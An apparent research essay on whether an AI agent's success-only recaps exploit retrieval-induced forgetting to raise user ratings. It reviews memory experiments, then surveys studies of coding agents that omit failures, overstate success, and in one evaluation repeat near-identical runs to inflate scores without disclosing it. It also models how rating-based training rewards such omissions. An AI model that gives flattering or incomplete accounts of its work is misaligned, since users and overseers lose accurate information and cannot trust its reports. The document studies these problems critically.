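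Two studies resemble the recap more closely because people practised only neutral material. In *Retrieval-induced forgetting of negative stimuli*, Kuhbandner, Bäuml and Stiedl (2008) showed 60 students words from categories such as food and tools, and paired each word with a picture. Some words appeared with a neutral picture for some students and a negative one for others, so differences between the words could not explain the results. On average, practising other, neutral items made the students forget the negative items as much as the neutral ones.

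But the students forgot less when the negative picture was more intense. The correlation was moderate (0.44), but it was based on only 23 pictures, so the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to strong. The same words showed no such pattern when they appeared with neutral pictures, which suggests the emotion mattered. Kuhbandner and colleagues think very negative items hold people's attention individually and so have weaker connections to everything else. Such items would then intrude less when people recall something related.

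*Effortful retrieval of semantic memories induces forgetting of related negative and neutral episodic memories* (Greer, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people studied words such as "cloudy" and "hurricane" under the heading "weather". They then used a few letters as cues to come up with new weather words, all of them neutral, such as "rainy". This practice made them worse at recalling the studied words. The odds of recalling a negative word were about 45% higher if its category had not been practised, compared with 30% for a neutral word, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically reliable. In a second experiment, 78 students studied only neutral words, but some categories were preceded by a negative photograph. The students forgot words from both kinds of category, and those who found the practice harder forgot more. A recap supplies the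 successes in full, so it would probably demand less effort than the practice in these experiments.

Other studies found no forgetting. Greer and colleagues cite four in which people met negative words again during practice, and suggest that this upset them enough to disrupt the forgetting. By contrast, *Retrieval-induced forgetting of autobiographical memory details* (Wessel and Hauer) found forgetting for negative personal memories but not for positive ones. So did the first experiment in *Mood and retrieval-induced forgetting of positive and negative autobiographical memories* (Harris, Sharman and colleagues, 2010). Harris and colleagues attribute their result to participants recalling more of the positive baseline memories than of the negative ones. This is puzzling, since a higher baseline should make a loss easier to detect.

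| Study | What people practised | Forgetting of negative material |
|---|---|---|
| Barnier and colleagues | Personal memories with the same emotional tone | Yes |
| Stone and colleagues | Personal memories with the same emotional tone | Yes, in speakers and listeners |
| Wessel and Hauer | Details of personal memories | Yes, but none for positive memories |
| Harris and colleagues, first experiment | Personal memories | Yes, but none for positive memories |
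| Kuhbandner and colleagues | Neutral words with pictures | Yes on average, but less for the most intense |
| Greer and colleagues | New neutral words | Yes |
| Four studies cited by Greer and colleagues | Lists that included negative words | No |

A recap of successes is most like the practice in the neutral-practice studies, because it doesn't revisit the user's failures. In both of those studies, people forgot negative material, but the material was words and pictures rather than events from their own lives.

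People may also differ in how easily they forget bad experiences. Storm and Jobe (2012), in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting Predicts Failure to Recall Negative Autobiographical Memories*, found that people who showed less retrieval-induced forgetting recalled more negative events from their lives. Su and Hyodo (2021) report the same relation in *Intercorrelations Between RIF and Emotional Autobiographical Memory*. Edginton, Conway and Loveday, in *Positivity bias in past and future episodic thinking*, found that the amount of this forgetting predicted how positive people's memories were.

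These correlations are consistent with the idea that retrieval-induced forgetting keeps bad memories out of mind, but low mood could also explain them. Edginton and colleagues found that people with more anxiety and depression had less positive memories, and Kuhbandner and colleagues found that people prone to negative feelings showed less forgetting of negative items. The correlations also don't show that reminding someone of particular successes would make them forget particular failures.

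### Links, differences and mood

People usually connect the events of their lives, and these connections can prevent retrieval-induced forgetting. Stone and colleagues therefore find it somewhat unexpected that people forget personal memories this way. One explanation, which Barnier and colleagues also suggested, is that the events in these experiments were largely unrelated. Two tragedies years apart, for example, may share only a cue word. An agent's tasks within a project often share people, files and deadlines, so the experiments may overstate how much a recap would make a user forget.

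Whether connecting memories prevents forgetting depends on which memories a person connects. Bäuml and Kliegl describe an experiment by Anderson, Green and McCulloch (2000) in which people looked for similarities among items they had studied. Those who connected practised items with unpractised ones showed no forgetting, but those who connected only the unpractised items with each other still forgot them. Coherent passages also prevented forgetting in Chan's 2009 experiment.

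By the same reasoning, linking the lost contracts to the rebuilt index would help protect the memory of the loss, because the recap mentions the index. A user who thinks "it lost the contracts and billed a customer twice" has linked two failures that the recap omits, so neither memory would help protect the other.

Bäuml and Kliegl report that the forgetting also shrank or disappeared when Smith and Hunt (2000) asked people how the items in a category differed. Finding similarities and finding differences could both help by reducing competition between items. A similarity could let a practised item lead a person to an unpractised one, while a difference could make the unpractised one less likely to come to mind in the first place. A user who remembers the double bill as the only mistake that reached a customer might not think of it while reading about imported invoices, and so would have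 no need to suppress it.

A bad mood during practice seems to have a similar effect. Bäuml and Kuhbandner (2007) showed people negative or neutral pictures just before practice. Both groups remembered the practised items better, but only the people in a neutral mood forgot the others. The proposed reason is that a negative mood makes people concentrate on individual items. Greer and colleagues also describe a study by Koessler and colleagues in which a stressful social situation prevented the forgetting, possibly because the stress hormone cortisol disrupts the control needed to suppress the other items.

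These experiments looked at people's mood during practice, not when they first saw the material. A recap might therefore cause no forgetting while a user is still angry about the double bill. It could cause some once the user has calmed down, though by then the delay may be long enough to weaken or reverse the effect. The evidence on mood is mixed, since Harris and colleagues found that people forgot negative memories regardless of their level of dysphoria, or general low mood.

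### Typical and unusual failures

Chu and colleagues found forgetting only for common members of a category, which might mean that people are more likely to forget a typical failure this way than an odd one. Their evidence that people did not forget uncommon words is modest, though. Among people who studied the list once, the listeners' data favoured no forgetting over some forgetting by about three to one, and the speakers' data hardly favoured either.

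Other studies have found otherwise. Chu and colleagues cite Williams and Zacks, who repeated the 1994 experiment and found equal forgetting for common and uncommon words. Jakab and Raaijmakers also found that an item's strength made no difference. In a study by Sharman that Somos and colleagues describe, people performed or watched familiar and bizarre actions and then immediately practised half of them. They forgot unpractised actions of both kinds, so even odd events can be forgotten this way.

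"Typical" can also mean either representative of a category or quick to come to mind. Chu and colleagues chose their common words by the second meaning, asking 48 students how quickly each word came to mind when they thought of its category. For fruit, the most representative members are usually also the quickest to come to mind. This may not be true of an agent's failures. A small error in a routine report is representative of the agent's work but easy to overlook, while a serious and unusual mistake may be the first thing the user thinks of. If competition causes the forgetting, the amount of forgetting depends on how readily a failure comes to mind when the user reads about a success, and representative failures won't always come to mind readily.

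### A missed deadline and a wrong figure

Suppose the agent filed a firm's tax return late, and the user paid a penalty and spent a week sorting out the consequences. The agent also put a wrong figure in one of 40 weekly sales reports, and the user noticed and corrected it. A recap then lists the agent's other filings and the 39 accurate reports. The experiments did not compare failures like these, so we can only infer which one the user is more likely to forget.

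Several things could help the user remember the late return. It was upsetting, it stands out from the agent's other work, and the penalty notice or a call from the accountant could bring it back to mind. The week of trouble also gives the user more ways to reach the memory, though it may not protect the memory from suppression, because the recap leaves out that week too. But a failure that comes to mind so easily might compete strongly with the successes and so be suppressed more. The finding that people forgot intense pictures less is weak evidence against this.

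The wrong figure had no lasting consequences and closely resembles the reports in the recap, so the accurate reports could easily come to mind instead when the user thinks back. But the user might well have forgotten the figure without any recap. If only 20% of users would otherwise remember it, a recap can lower that by at most 20 percentage points. If 90% would remember the late return, recall of it could fall much further. The memory of the figure may also be too weak to compete with the successes. In that case, inhibition would not affect it, and any loss would have to come from blocking or a change of context.

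The user is therefore more likely to forget the wrong figure. The recap probably contributes to this, but that inference is much less secure. If asked what went wrong, the user might mention only the late return.

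## How changed recall changes a rating

A user who has forgotten that a figure in the sales report was wrong may still rate the agent as if they remembered. They may have thought a little less of the agent when they corrected the figure, and kept that lower opinion after forgetting the reason. A recap that makes people forget failures will raise ratings only if people base their ratings on what they can recall at the time.

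### Opinions formed at the time and opinions formed later

In *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, Hastie and Park (1986) distinguished memory-based judgements from on-line judgements. People make a memory-based judgement when they have no opinion until someone asks for one, so they recall what evidence they can and judge from that. They make an on-line judgement when they form an opinion early and adjust it as new evidence arrives. They can later report that opinion without recalling any of the evidence.

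Only a memory-based judgement has to change when recall changes. In the ten-task case, a user might instead update their opinion as each task finishes, thinking better of the agent after it imports the invoices and worse of it after the double bill. If they report that opinion at the end of the month, the rating doesn't depend on whether they still recall the double bill. The recap could still raise the rating, but only if the user took it as new evidence about the agent.

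People are most likely to judge as they go when they have a reason to, such as wanting to form an impression of someone. A user who decides after each task whether to trust the agent with the next one has such a reason. A user who is unexpectedly asked about one aspect of the work, such as how carefully the agent handled customers' data, will probably have to judge from memory. Many ratings will combine judgments made during the work with judgments made from memory.

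Even people who think back do not give every event equal weight. According to *Peak and end effects on remembered enjoyment of eating*, by Robinson, Blissett and Higgs, the most intense moments of an experience and its last few moments disproportionately influence how pleasant people remember it being. If the double bill was both the worst of the four failures and the last, it could largely determine the rating, and forgetting the other three would change little.

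### A one-sided pamphlet and a choice of treatment

Coman and colleagues' 2013 study of medical pamphlets provides the most direct evidence that a selective written account can change a decision through forgetting. In their first experiment, students read about Wheeler's syndrome, a disease invented for the study, and about Laura, an imaginary best friend who had it. They then studied four treatments, each with three advantages and three disadvantages for someone with Laura's medical history.

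Five minutes later, the students spent seven minutes with a pamphlet that gave either only the advantages or only the disadvantages of two of the treatments. After another break, they saw the name of each treatment and tried to recall everything they had learned about it. If the pamphlet gave only advantages, Coman and colleagues compared recall of the disadvantages it left out with recall of the disadvantages of the other two treatments. If it gave only disadvantages, they made the same comparison for advantages.

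The students recalled fewer of the omitted points than of the baseline points, but the evidence is slightly weaker than the paper claims. It reports F(1,18) = 4.23 and p < .05, but that F value gives a p-value of about .055. F compares the size of a difference with the random variation in the data, and with these degrees of freedom it has to reach 4.41 to pass the .05 threshold. The degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis covered 20 students, although the paper describes 24 and mentions excluding only two.

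In the second experiment, people also had to choose a treatment. A pamphlet that lists a treatment's advantages makes those advantages easier to remember, so people might choose that treatment even if they had forgotten nothing. To address this, Coman and colleagues filled the pamphlet with points that had no bearing on Laura's case and withheld her medical history until it was time to choose.

For example, some students learned that a treatment was recommended for people with lupus, which Laura didn't have, but unsuitable for people with stomach problems, which she did. The pamphlet then repeated only the point about lupus. Remembering that point better gives no reason to choose the treatment for Laura. But if reading it made the warning about stomach problems harder to recall, the treatment would seem safer for her than those the pamphlet did not cover, so these students should have preferred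 a treatment from the pamphlet.

Other students learned advantages that mattered to Laura and disadvantages that didn't. Their pamphlet repeated only the disadvantages of two treatments. If they forgot the advantages of those two, they should have preferred one of the other treatments.

Of the 48 students, 33 (69%) chose as the forgetting would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance (p < .02; 95% confidence interval about 55% to 80%). Half of the students took a recall test before choosing, but they chose in much the same way as the other half, so the test did not cause the bias.

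Among the 24 students who took the recall test, those who forgot more were more likely to choose as predicted. Each additional 10 points of forgetting multiplied the odds by about 1.6, although the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to a factor of 2.4. How much the pamphlet improved a student's memory of the repeated points did not predict the choice.

The irrelevant statements rule out better memory for useful facts as an explanation, but they may not rule out the pamphlet's tone. Students may have come to like two treatments because they read only good things about them, or to dislike them because they read only bad things. Either reaction would lead to the same choices as forgetting. The students also had no reason to discount what they read, because they didn't yet know Laura's history. The relation between each student's forgetting and choice is evidence against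 tone as the explanation, but it comes from only 24 people.

Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to an agent's recap. The students had to mark each statement in the pamphlet as an advantage or a disadvantage, so they thought about the statements more than a user skimming a recap would, which may have increased the forgetting. They also chose within about 15 minutes of reading the pamphlet, and Coman and colleagues say they can't be sure that the bias would last through a long delay.

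A choice may also be easier to change than a rating. The researchers designed the four treatments to be about equally good for Laura, so forgetting one warning could change which treatment a student picked. The same lapse might change the rating of a single agent only slightly.

### Forgotten traits and unchanged impressions

Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2005), in *Social metacognitive judgments*, found that forgetting people's traits made no difference to ratings of how likeable they were. In their first experiment, 96 students learned about four people from photographs and lists of traits. Each person had five neutral traits. Two also had five positive traits, such as "loyal", and the other two had five negative ones, such as "selfish". The students practised recalling the neutral traits of one person of each kind, and practised unrelated words, such as fruits, for the other two. They rated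 how likeable each person was by marking a 15.4 cm line, once before the practice and again about five minutes after it.

A second experiment, with 64 students, gave each person positive, negative and neutral traits together. A third, with 40 students, replaced the traits with behaviour, such as "tells lies to impress people", and asked for ratings only after practice, so students couldn't repeat an earlier answer. The table shows recall of the positive and negative items, which nobody practised, and the likeability ratings after practice.

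| Unpractised items | Recalled after practice of neutral items (%) | Baseline recall (%) | Likeability after practice of neutral items (cm) | Baseline likeability (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative traits, first experiment | 40 | 51 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Positive traits, first experiment | 34 | 43 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Mixed traits, second experiment | 36 | 44 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Negative behaviour, third experiment | 46 | 59 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
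| Positive behaviour, third experiment | 43 | 47 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

Students forgot the unpractised items in all three experiments, but none of the differences in likeability were reliable. If the ratings had followed the mix of traits that students could recall, the ratings would have changed a good deal. In the first experiment, for people with negative traits, practice also raised recall of their neutral traits from 43% to 71%. Negative traits therefore fell from about 54% to about 36% of what students recalled about such a person, but the person seemed just as unlikeable to them.

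Storm and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how many positive or negative traits a student recalled and how much the student liked the person (−0.03 and 0.02). This fits the on-line account well. The researchers had asked students to form impressions of the people and had told them they might later play a game with one of them, so the students had a reason to form their opinions while reading.

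The missing correlation may be weaker evidence about memory than it seems. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, argues that a test asking people to recall the original information can miss what they had in mind when they made a judgement. In a direct comparison, Moser found a relation between memory and judgement with a measure that participants generated themselves, but not with a recall test. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* makes a similar case for fuller measures of memory. But this objection doesn't explain why the average ratings stayed the same after practice had clearly lowered recall, and those averages are the stronger evidence.

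Ratings of honesty seem to behave in the same way. *Retrieval-induced forgetting and judgements in impression formation* (Fernandes, 2011) reports several experiments in which students forgot positive or negative traits but their impressions did not change significantly. The forgetting did affect a behavioural task when students did the task before the recall test, but Fernandes found a rebound instead when they did it afterwards. People may therefore act on a change in memory that doesn't show in their ratings, though the rebound makes the results hard to interpret.

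### Choosing a candidate from memory

Forgetting has changed people's judgements when they did not know beforehand what they would be judging. *Memory dynamics and decision making in younger and older adults* (Lechuga, Gómez-Ariza and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 experiment by Iglesias-Parro and Gómez-Ariza that used two job candidates. Each had three qualities that would help someone sell insurance by telephone, such as verbal fluency, and three irrelevant ones, such as being single. Participants thought they were taking part in a memory study. They learned all the qualities, then practised recalling one candidate's irrelevant ones. The researchers then asked which man they would hire.

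Participants forgot some of the practised candidate's useful qualities and tended to choose the other candidate. As with the pamphlets, better memory for the practised qualities gave participants no direct reason for their choice, but it might have influenced the choice by making the useful qualities less likely to come to mind when they thought about the practised candidate.

In *Inhibition as an adaptive mechanism in memory-based choices*, Iglesias-Parro, Gómez-Ariza and Arias (2009) had some people read the irrelevant qualities aloud instead of recalling them. These people showed neither forgetting nor a bias in their choice. The effect on hiring therefore seems to depend on whether people recall the qualities or read them.

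Lechuga and colleagues repeated the comparison with 39 younger and 42 older adults. Younger adults who had practised recalling one candidate's irrelevant qualities later recalled 21% of that candidate's useful qualities, compared with 43% of the other candidate's. When asked whom to hire, 84% chose the other candidate, although a separate group of students who saw all the information at once had split evenly. Younger adults who only read the irrelevant qualities aloud remembered them just as well, but they forgot none of the useful ones and split 55% to 45% between the candidates.

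The older adults also forgot useful qualities after recall practice (recall was 26% against 38%), yet exactly half chose each candidate. Lechuga and colleagues suggest that older people may be more inclined to form an impression of someone while learning about them, and so depend less on memory when they choose. They did not measure how participants made their decisions, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, a recap that made two users forget the same failures might still affect their ratings differently.

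The results for reading aloud give reason to doubt that a recap would influence a user much by causing forgetting, at least if the user only skims it. The students given the medical pamphlet also only read the statements, but they had to classify each one.

A later pair of experiments suggests that memories of failures may be harder to alter than memories of successes. In *Altering the past to shape the future*, Wu and Coman (2023) gave people one past case in which a controversial policy had succeeded and one in which it had failed, then asked about using the policy in a new case. In the first experiment, people who heard others discuss unimportant features of the successful case became less able to recall its important features. Hearing about unimportant features of the failed case had no such effect. In the second experiment, people who heard about the success became less supportive of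 the policy than a control group, while those who heard about the failure did not change their support.

Wu and Coman suspect that people give more attention to negative information, which could protect it from forgetting. If so, a recap might not weaken users' memory of the failures that matter most to a rating. But students in experiments by Storm and colleagues forgot negative traits about as much as positive ones, so it is unclear whether negative information is generally protected.

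Remembering more does not always change decisions either. In *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?* (Abel, 2025), people played a game in which some players cooperated with them and others cheated them. They then took a memory test about the players, alone or in groups of three. In the second experiment, groups correctly identified 71% of the cooperators and cheats, while people working alone identified 47%. Yet those who had worked in groups made no better decisions afterwards about whom to cooperate with. They relied on their own dealings with the players and made little use of what others had told them. A user who dealt with the double bill personally might likewise give that experience more weight than the recap.

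The experiments fit the distinction between on-line and memory-based judgements fairly well. Ratings stayed the same when researchers had told people to form impressions, and choices shifted when people learned only afterwards what they had to decide. But the two sets of experiments also differed in their materials and in whether people gave a rating or made a choice, so the distinction may not fully explain the results. A better test would give all users the same ten tasks and tell only half of them at the start that they would have to rate the agent.

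### Rehearsing only the good parts

A recap could also raise a rating by making the successes easier to remember, even if the user forgets none of the failures. Robinson, Blissett and Higgs (2012) tested something similar in *Changing memory of food enjoyment to increase food liking, choice and intake*. They had 58 students rate a chicken ready meal while eating it, and the groups liked it about equally. Straight afterwards, one group wrote about what they had enjoyed in the meal. The others wrote about their journey to campus, a meal from the day before or neutral facts about the lunch, such as its ingredients.

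The next day, the students answered questions much like those on a product survey: how enjoyable the lunch had been, whether they would enjoy it again and whether they would recommend it. Those who had written about the good parts gave an average rating of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 5.2 to 5.4 in the other groups. Recalling the meal did not by itself raise the ratings, since the group that wrote neutral facts about it rated it no higher than the groups that wrote about something else.

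In a second study, students who had described what they enjoyed about a piece of quiche took more quiche from a buffet the next day than students who had listed its ingredients. Robinson and colleagues left out three students from the first group who had mentioned bad points when asked for good ones, which may have biased the comparison by leaving that group with people who liked the quiche more.

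Whitelock and Robinson (2018) did not find the same benefit in a larger study, *Remembered Meal Satisfaction, Satiety, and Later Snack Food Intake*. They had 128 people eat a pasta salad and then each write for six minutes about either what had satisfied them about the meal, what had dissatisfied them, or their journey to campus. Three hours later, the groups did not reliably differ in how satisfying they remembered the meal overall (p = .16). Those who had written about the bad points remembered being less satisfied with how filling it was, but writing about the good points made no reliable difference.

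The shorter wait might explain the discrepancy, because people may need less help remembering a meal after three hours than after a day. Still, Whitelock and Robinson used groups about three times as large and preregistered their analysis, so the benefit of rehearsing good points is uncertain. Neither study measured whether people forgot the bad points. Participants also had to think of the good points themselves, whereas an agent's recap supplies them.

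Time alone may weaken the influence of a failure on a rating. Robinson (2011), in *Episodic memory and food choice*, found that a disappointing experience with a food lowered people's liking for it a day later but not a week later. If the same happens with an agent's mistakes, users who rate it after a week might be more generous even without a recap. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the recap, a study would need a group of users without recaps at each delay.

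### The ten-task case in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much a recap could change a purely memory-based rating. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates from a study of agents. Assume that the rating equals the share of successes among the tasks the user recalls. If the user recalls each of the six successes with probability s and each of the four failures with probability f, the expected numbers are 6s successes and 4f failures, which gives a share of

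6s ÷ (6s + 4f).

| Effect of the recap | s | f | Successes recalled | Failures recalled | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Strengthens successes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 68% |
| Strengthens successes and weakens failures | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 72% |
| Strengthens successes and also helps recall of failures | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 64% |

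Without a recap, the share of successes among the outcomes a user recalls matches the agent's true record if the user forgets successes and failures at the same rate. A user who could recall only a fifth of each would still arrive at 60%.

The recap raises the share by almost 8 points by strengthening memory for the successes, and by a little under 5 more by making users forget some of the failures. The first effect is larger here because it changes recall by a larger proportion. The ratio of successes to failures in memory is 1.5 × s/f. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies that ratio by 1.4, while lowering f from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies it by 1.25.

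Recall rates from an experiment give a similar balance. Chu and colleagues' listeners who studied the list once recalled 82% of practised common words, 48% of baseline ones and 35% of unpractised related ones. At these rates, the share of successes among recalled outcomes would rise from 60% to 72% through strengthening, then to 78% through forgetting. About two thirds of the increase would come from better memory for the successes. A recap that the user reads once would probably strengthen memory less than hearing each word three times.

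The last row of the table covers the case where a recap sent long after the work reminds the user of some failures. The share is still above 60% because recall of the successes has improved even more, so the user can remember more failures and still give a more flattering rating. The rating would fall below the agent's true record only if the recap improved recall of the failures by a larger proportion than it improved recall of the successes.

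Users may not count every task equally. If each failure counts twice as much as a success, the score without a recap is 43%. It rises to 51% with strengthening alone and to 57% when forgetting is added. The total change is a little larger than before, but strengthening still accounts for more of it than forgetting does. If one failure outweighs everything else, the score depends almost entirely on whether the user remembers it.

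All these changes would be smaller if the rating also drew on an impression the user formed during the work. Suppose half of the rating comes from this on-line impression, which stays at 60%, and half from what the user recalls. Strengthening and forgetting together would then raise the rating from 60% to 66% rather than 72%, and forgetting would account for only about 2 points of the increase. In the experiments by Storm and colleagues, memory appeared to contribute almost nothing to the ratings.

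### What the rating form asks the user to remember

A form with only an overall rating question does not remind the user of any particular task. To the extent that the user relies on memory, the score depends on what they recall unaided, and studies have found the most forgetting in this kind of recall. If the recap is on the same page, part-list cuing could make the failures even harder to recall.

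A form that lists all ten tasks for the user to mark supplies the missing cues. If the user then remembers how every task went, both s and f are 1 and the share returns to 60%, whatever the recap did to unaided recall. When Koutstaal and colleagues tested memory for small activities, specific cues removed the loss, though some forgetting might remain if inhibition had weakened the memories themselves. People also tend to judge things as less important if they at first failed to recall them, so a user reminded of a forgotten failure might still take it less seriously.

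A list item such as "Send the March invoices" might remind a user that the invoices went out, but not that one customer got two. "One customer received two invoices" would leave much less to memory. The list should come from a full record of the work, because a list drawn from the recap would include the same six successes and omit the same four failures. Users may learn from a full record about failures they never noticed, which would make their ratings better informed, but a study of forgetting would have to analyse those failures separately.

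Asking users to explain a score before giving it could backfire. Storm and colleagues suggest that forgetting might change people's impressions of someone if they had to use what they could still recall, for instance by writing sentences about that person. Users who had to answer "How did the agent do?" before giving a score might set aside an impression that had survived the forgetting and rely on the successes they could put into words. No one in those experiments had to do this, so it remains a conjecture.

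If users rated each task as soon as it ended, their ratings would mostly not depend on memory. But some failures become apparent only later. For example, the penalty for a late tax return may arrive weeks after the agent files it. A complete list of tasks at the end lets users consider these consequences without having to recall each task unaided.

An experiment could vary both the recap and the rating form. Half of the users would receive a recap of the successes. Within each half, some would give one overall score, while others would mark every task on a full list. If the recap raised only the overall scores, its effect would probably depend on users having to recall the tasks unaided. If it also raised the marks for individual tasks, users might be treating the recap as evidence that the work had gone better than they thought.

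To separate the effects of forgetting from those of strengthened memory, researchers could add a step similar to the use of irrelevant statements in the medical pamphlet. The recap could list only the agent's successes with files and folders, and the form could ask only how well it had handled customers' money. Remembering the file work better should not raise that rating, but forgetting the double bill could. The researchers would also need to ask what users remembered about the billing, because a positive account of the file work might improve their opinion of the agent in general.

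## Selective recaps by AI agents and the rewards for them

A recap can change recall and ratings in these ways only if it leaves failures out. Most of the evidence on whether agents do this comes from coding agents, which write and run software for developers. Their reports often overstate success and omit important problems. There is much less evidence on whether agents leave out failures the user already knows about, which are the only ones an omission could make the user forget.

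### What agents' reports leave out

A readable report has to leave out most of the agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with automatic logs of their actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, while the median report made four claims. On average, reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

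This doesn't show that the reports favoured successes, since few users need to hear about every file an agent opened. To test for that, researchers would have to compare the share of successes that reports mention with the share of failures they mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did find that reports covered 1.6 percentage points less of the work when the developer later changed or deleted some of the agent's code.

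They also found that reports leaned towards the agent's original plan when the work had departed from it. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of actions of six types, such as reading and writing, and measured how much better the report fitted the plan than the log. This difference tended to be larger when the work had strayed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse because each report contained only about four claims. In the ten-task case, a recap of this kind might describe the move to the new system as the agent had planned it and omit the hours spent looking for the lost contracts.

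Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader could learn from coding agents' reports in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They used 37 coding tasks and 4,799 questions about what had happened, including failures, progress and remaining risks. A language model with the full record scored 92.7%, but one with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports scored 52.0%. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could supply most of the information their reports had left out. For example, one agent found that changing a password could cause a server error for some kinds of user account, but its progress reports did not explain this.

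In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap was still 35 points at the end. Failures made up a large part of the missing information, but so did ordinary facts and progress. This doesn't show that agents were more likely to leave out failures than successes, because failures may have been common.

The AI company Anthropic ran a test closer to the successes-only recap. It gave its Claude models records of coding work that contained visible failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral and others began by praising the work. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Claude Mythos 5 did so much less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose records in which another model had already misled the user, so these rates are probably higher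 than in ordinary use.

A summary can also mention a problem without making it sound like one. In another of Anthropic's tests, an existing script counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user why. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", although it warned that they skewed the results. A user who reads that description might not remember the zeros as a problem.

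### False claims of success

Agents also report successes that did not happen. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also classified 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong place.

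Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives much lower figures. In training episodes from environments that several models shared, the final report contradicted the work 0.18% of the time for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. But the measures are very different, because Anthropic counted only clear contradictions, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went further than the evidence. A recap that left out a failure could pass both checks.

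The rate also depends on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that agents claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs in some parts of the tau2-bench benchmark, but in only 3% in a telecom setting where the user could also act. A false claim may be harder to sustain when the user takes part in the work, though the settings may also differ in other ways.

It isn't clear that the problem is becoming more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems developers objected to, while the overall rate of problems fell. If, for example, problems fell from 20 to 10 per 100 sessions and the share involving inaccurate reports rose from 10% to 15%, inaccurate reports would still fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 sessions. The study could not count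 omissions that developers never noticed.

### Failures the user never saw

An account can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better method of training AI models. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by chance. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would falsely raise their scores.

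Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described the methods at length even though the methods achieved little. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

A reader who relied on the write-ups would never have learned of the repeated runs, and so could not have forgotten them. Studies that only count omissions in agents' reports cannot separate such cases from those where the user already knew about the omitted failures.

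### How training could favour selective recaps

Selective recaps could become more common even if nobody wanted them and the agent wasn't trying to affect anyone's memory. Suppose a company trains its agent on users' ratings. The agent's recaps vary because language models generate text partly at random, so some mention the double bill and others don't. Users rate the agent weeks later, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever came before the higher ratings. If recaps that mention only successes lead to slightly higher ratings on average, the agent will write more of them.

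Training of this kind favours the recap m with the highest value of

E[rating given what the user recalls after m] − p(m) × L(m).

Here E is the average over users, p(m) is the chance that the user notices that the recap leaves something out, and L(m) is how many points the user then takes off. A complete recap has no omission to notice, so its penalty is zero. If the selective recap would earn G more points than the complete one before any penalty, it wins when

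G > p × L.

The ten-task calculation gives some illustrative values. Suppose a complete recap strengthens memory for successes and failures equally, so the rating is 60 out of 100, and a user who notices an omission takes off 30 points.

| Effect of the selective recap | Rating before any penalty | Gain (G) | It wins if the chance of noticing is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens successes | 68 | 8 | 26% |
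| Strengthens successes and weakens failures | 72 | 12 | 41% |
| The same, but half the rating comes from an earlier impression | 66 | 6 | 21% |
| Strengthens successes and, to a lesser degree, failures | 64 | 4 | 12% |

In the first two rows, forgetting affects whether the selective recap earns the higher reward only if the chance of noticing is between 26% and 41%. Below that range, the selective recap earns the higher reward just by making the successes easier to remember. Above it, the penalty outweighs both that benefit and the effect of forgetting.

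The incentive to omit a failure could be much stronger if the user doesn't know about it. If the user knows about only two of the four failures and recalls successes and failures equally well, the rating would be 75, because six of the eight outcomes the user knows about are successes. A complete recap would reveal the other two failures and lower the rating to 60. Omitting them gains 15 points without any change in memory, and the user has less reason to suspect that anything is missing. The penalty might be larger if the user discovered the failures later, but ratings given before then would still reward the omission.

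Even a small advantage in ratings can change how often an agent writes selective recaps. In one common form of training, the company rewards the model for high ratings but penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Let Δ be a selective recap's advantage in expected rating, after any penalty for omissions, and let β be the strength of the penalty for changing behaviour. The model that best meets the training objective then has its odds of writing a selective recap multiplied by e^(Δ/β). If Δ is 2 points and β is 1 point, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so an agent that wrote selective recaps 20% of the time would then write them about 65% of the time.

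Simpler training could have a similar result even if recaps didn't affect ratings. A company might train an agent to imitate the agent's own work on the highest-rated projects. Those projects would contain few failures, so the training data would include few examples of how to report one.

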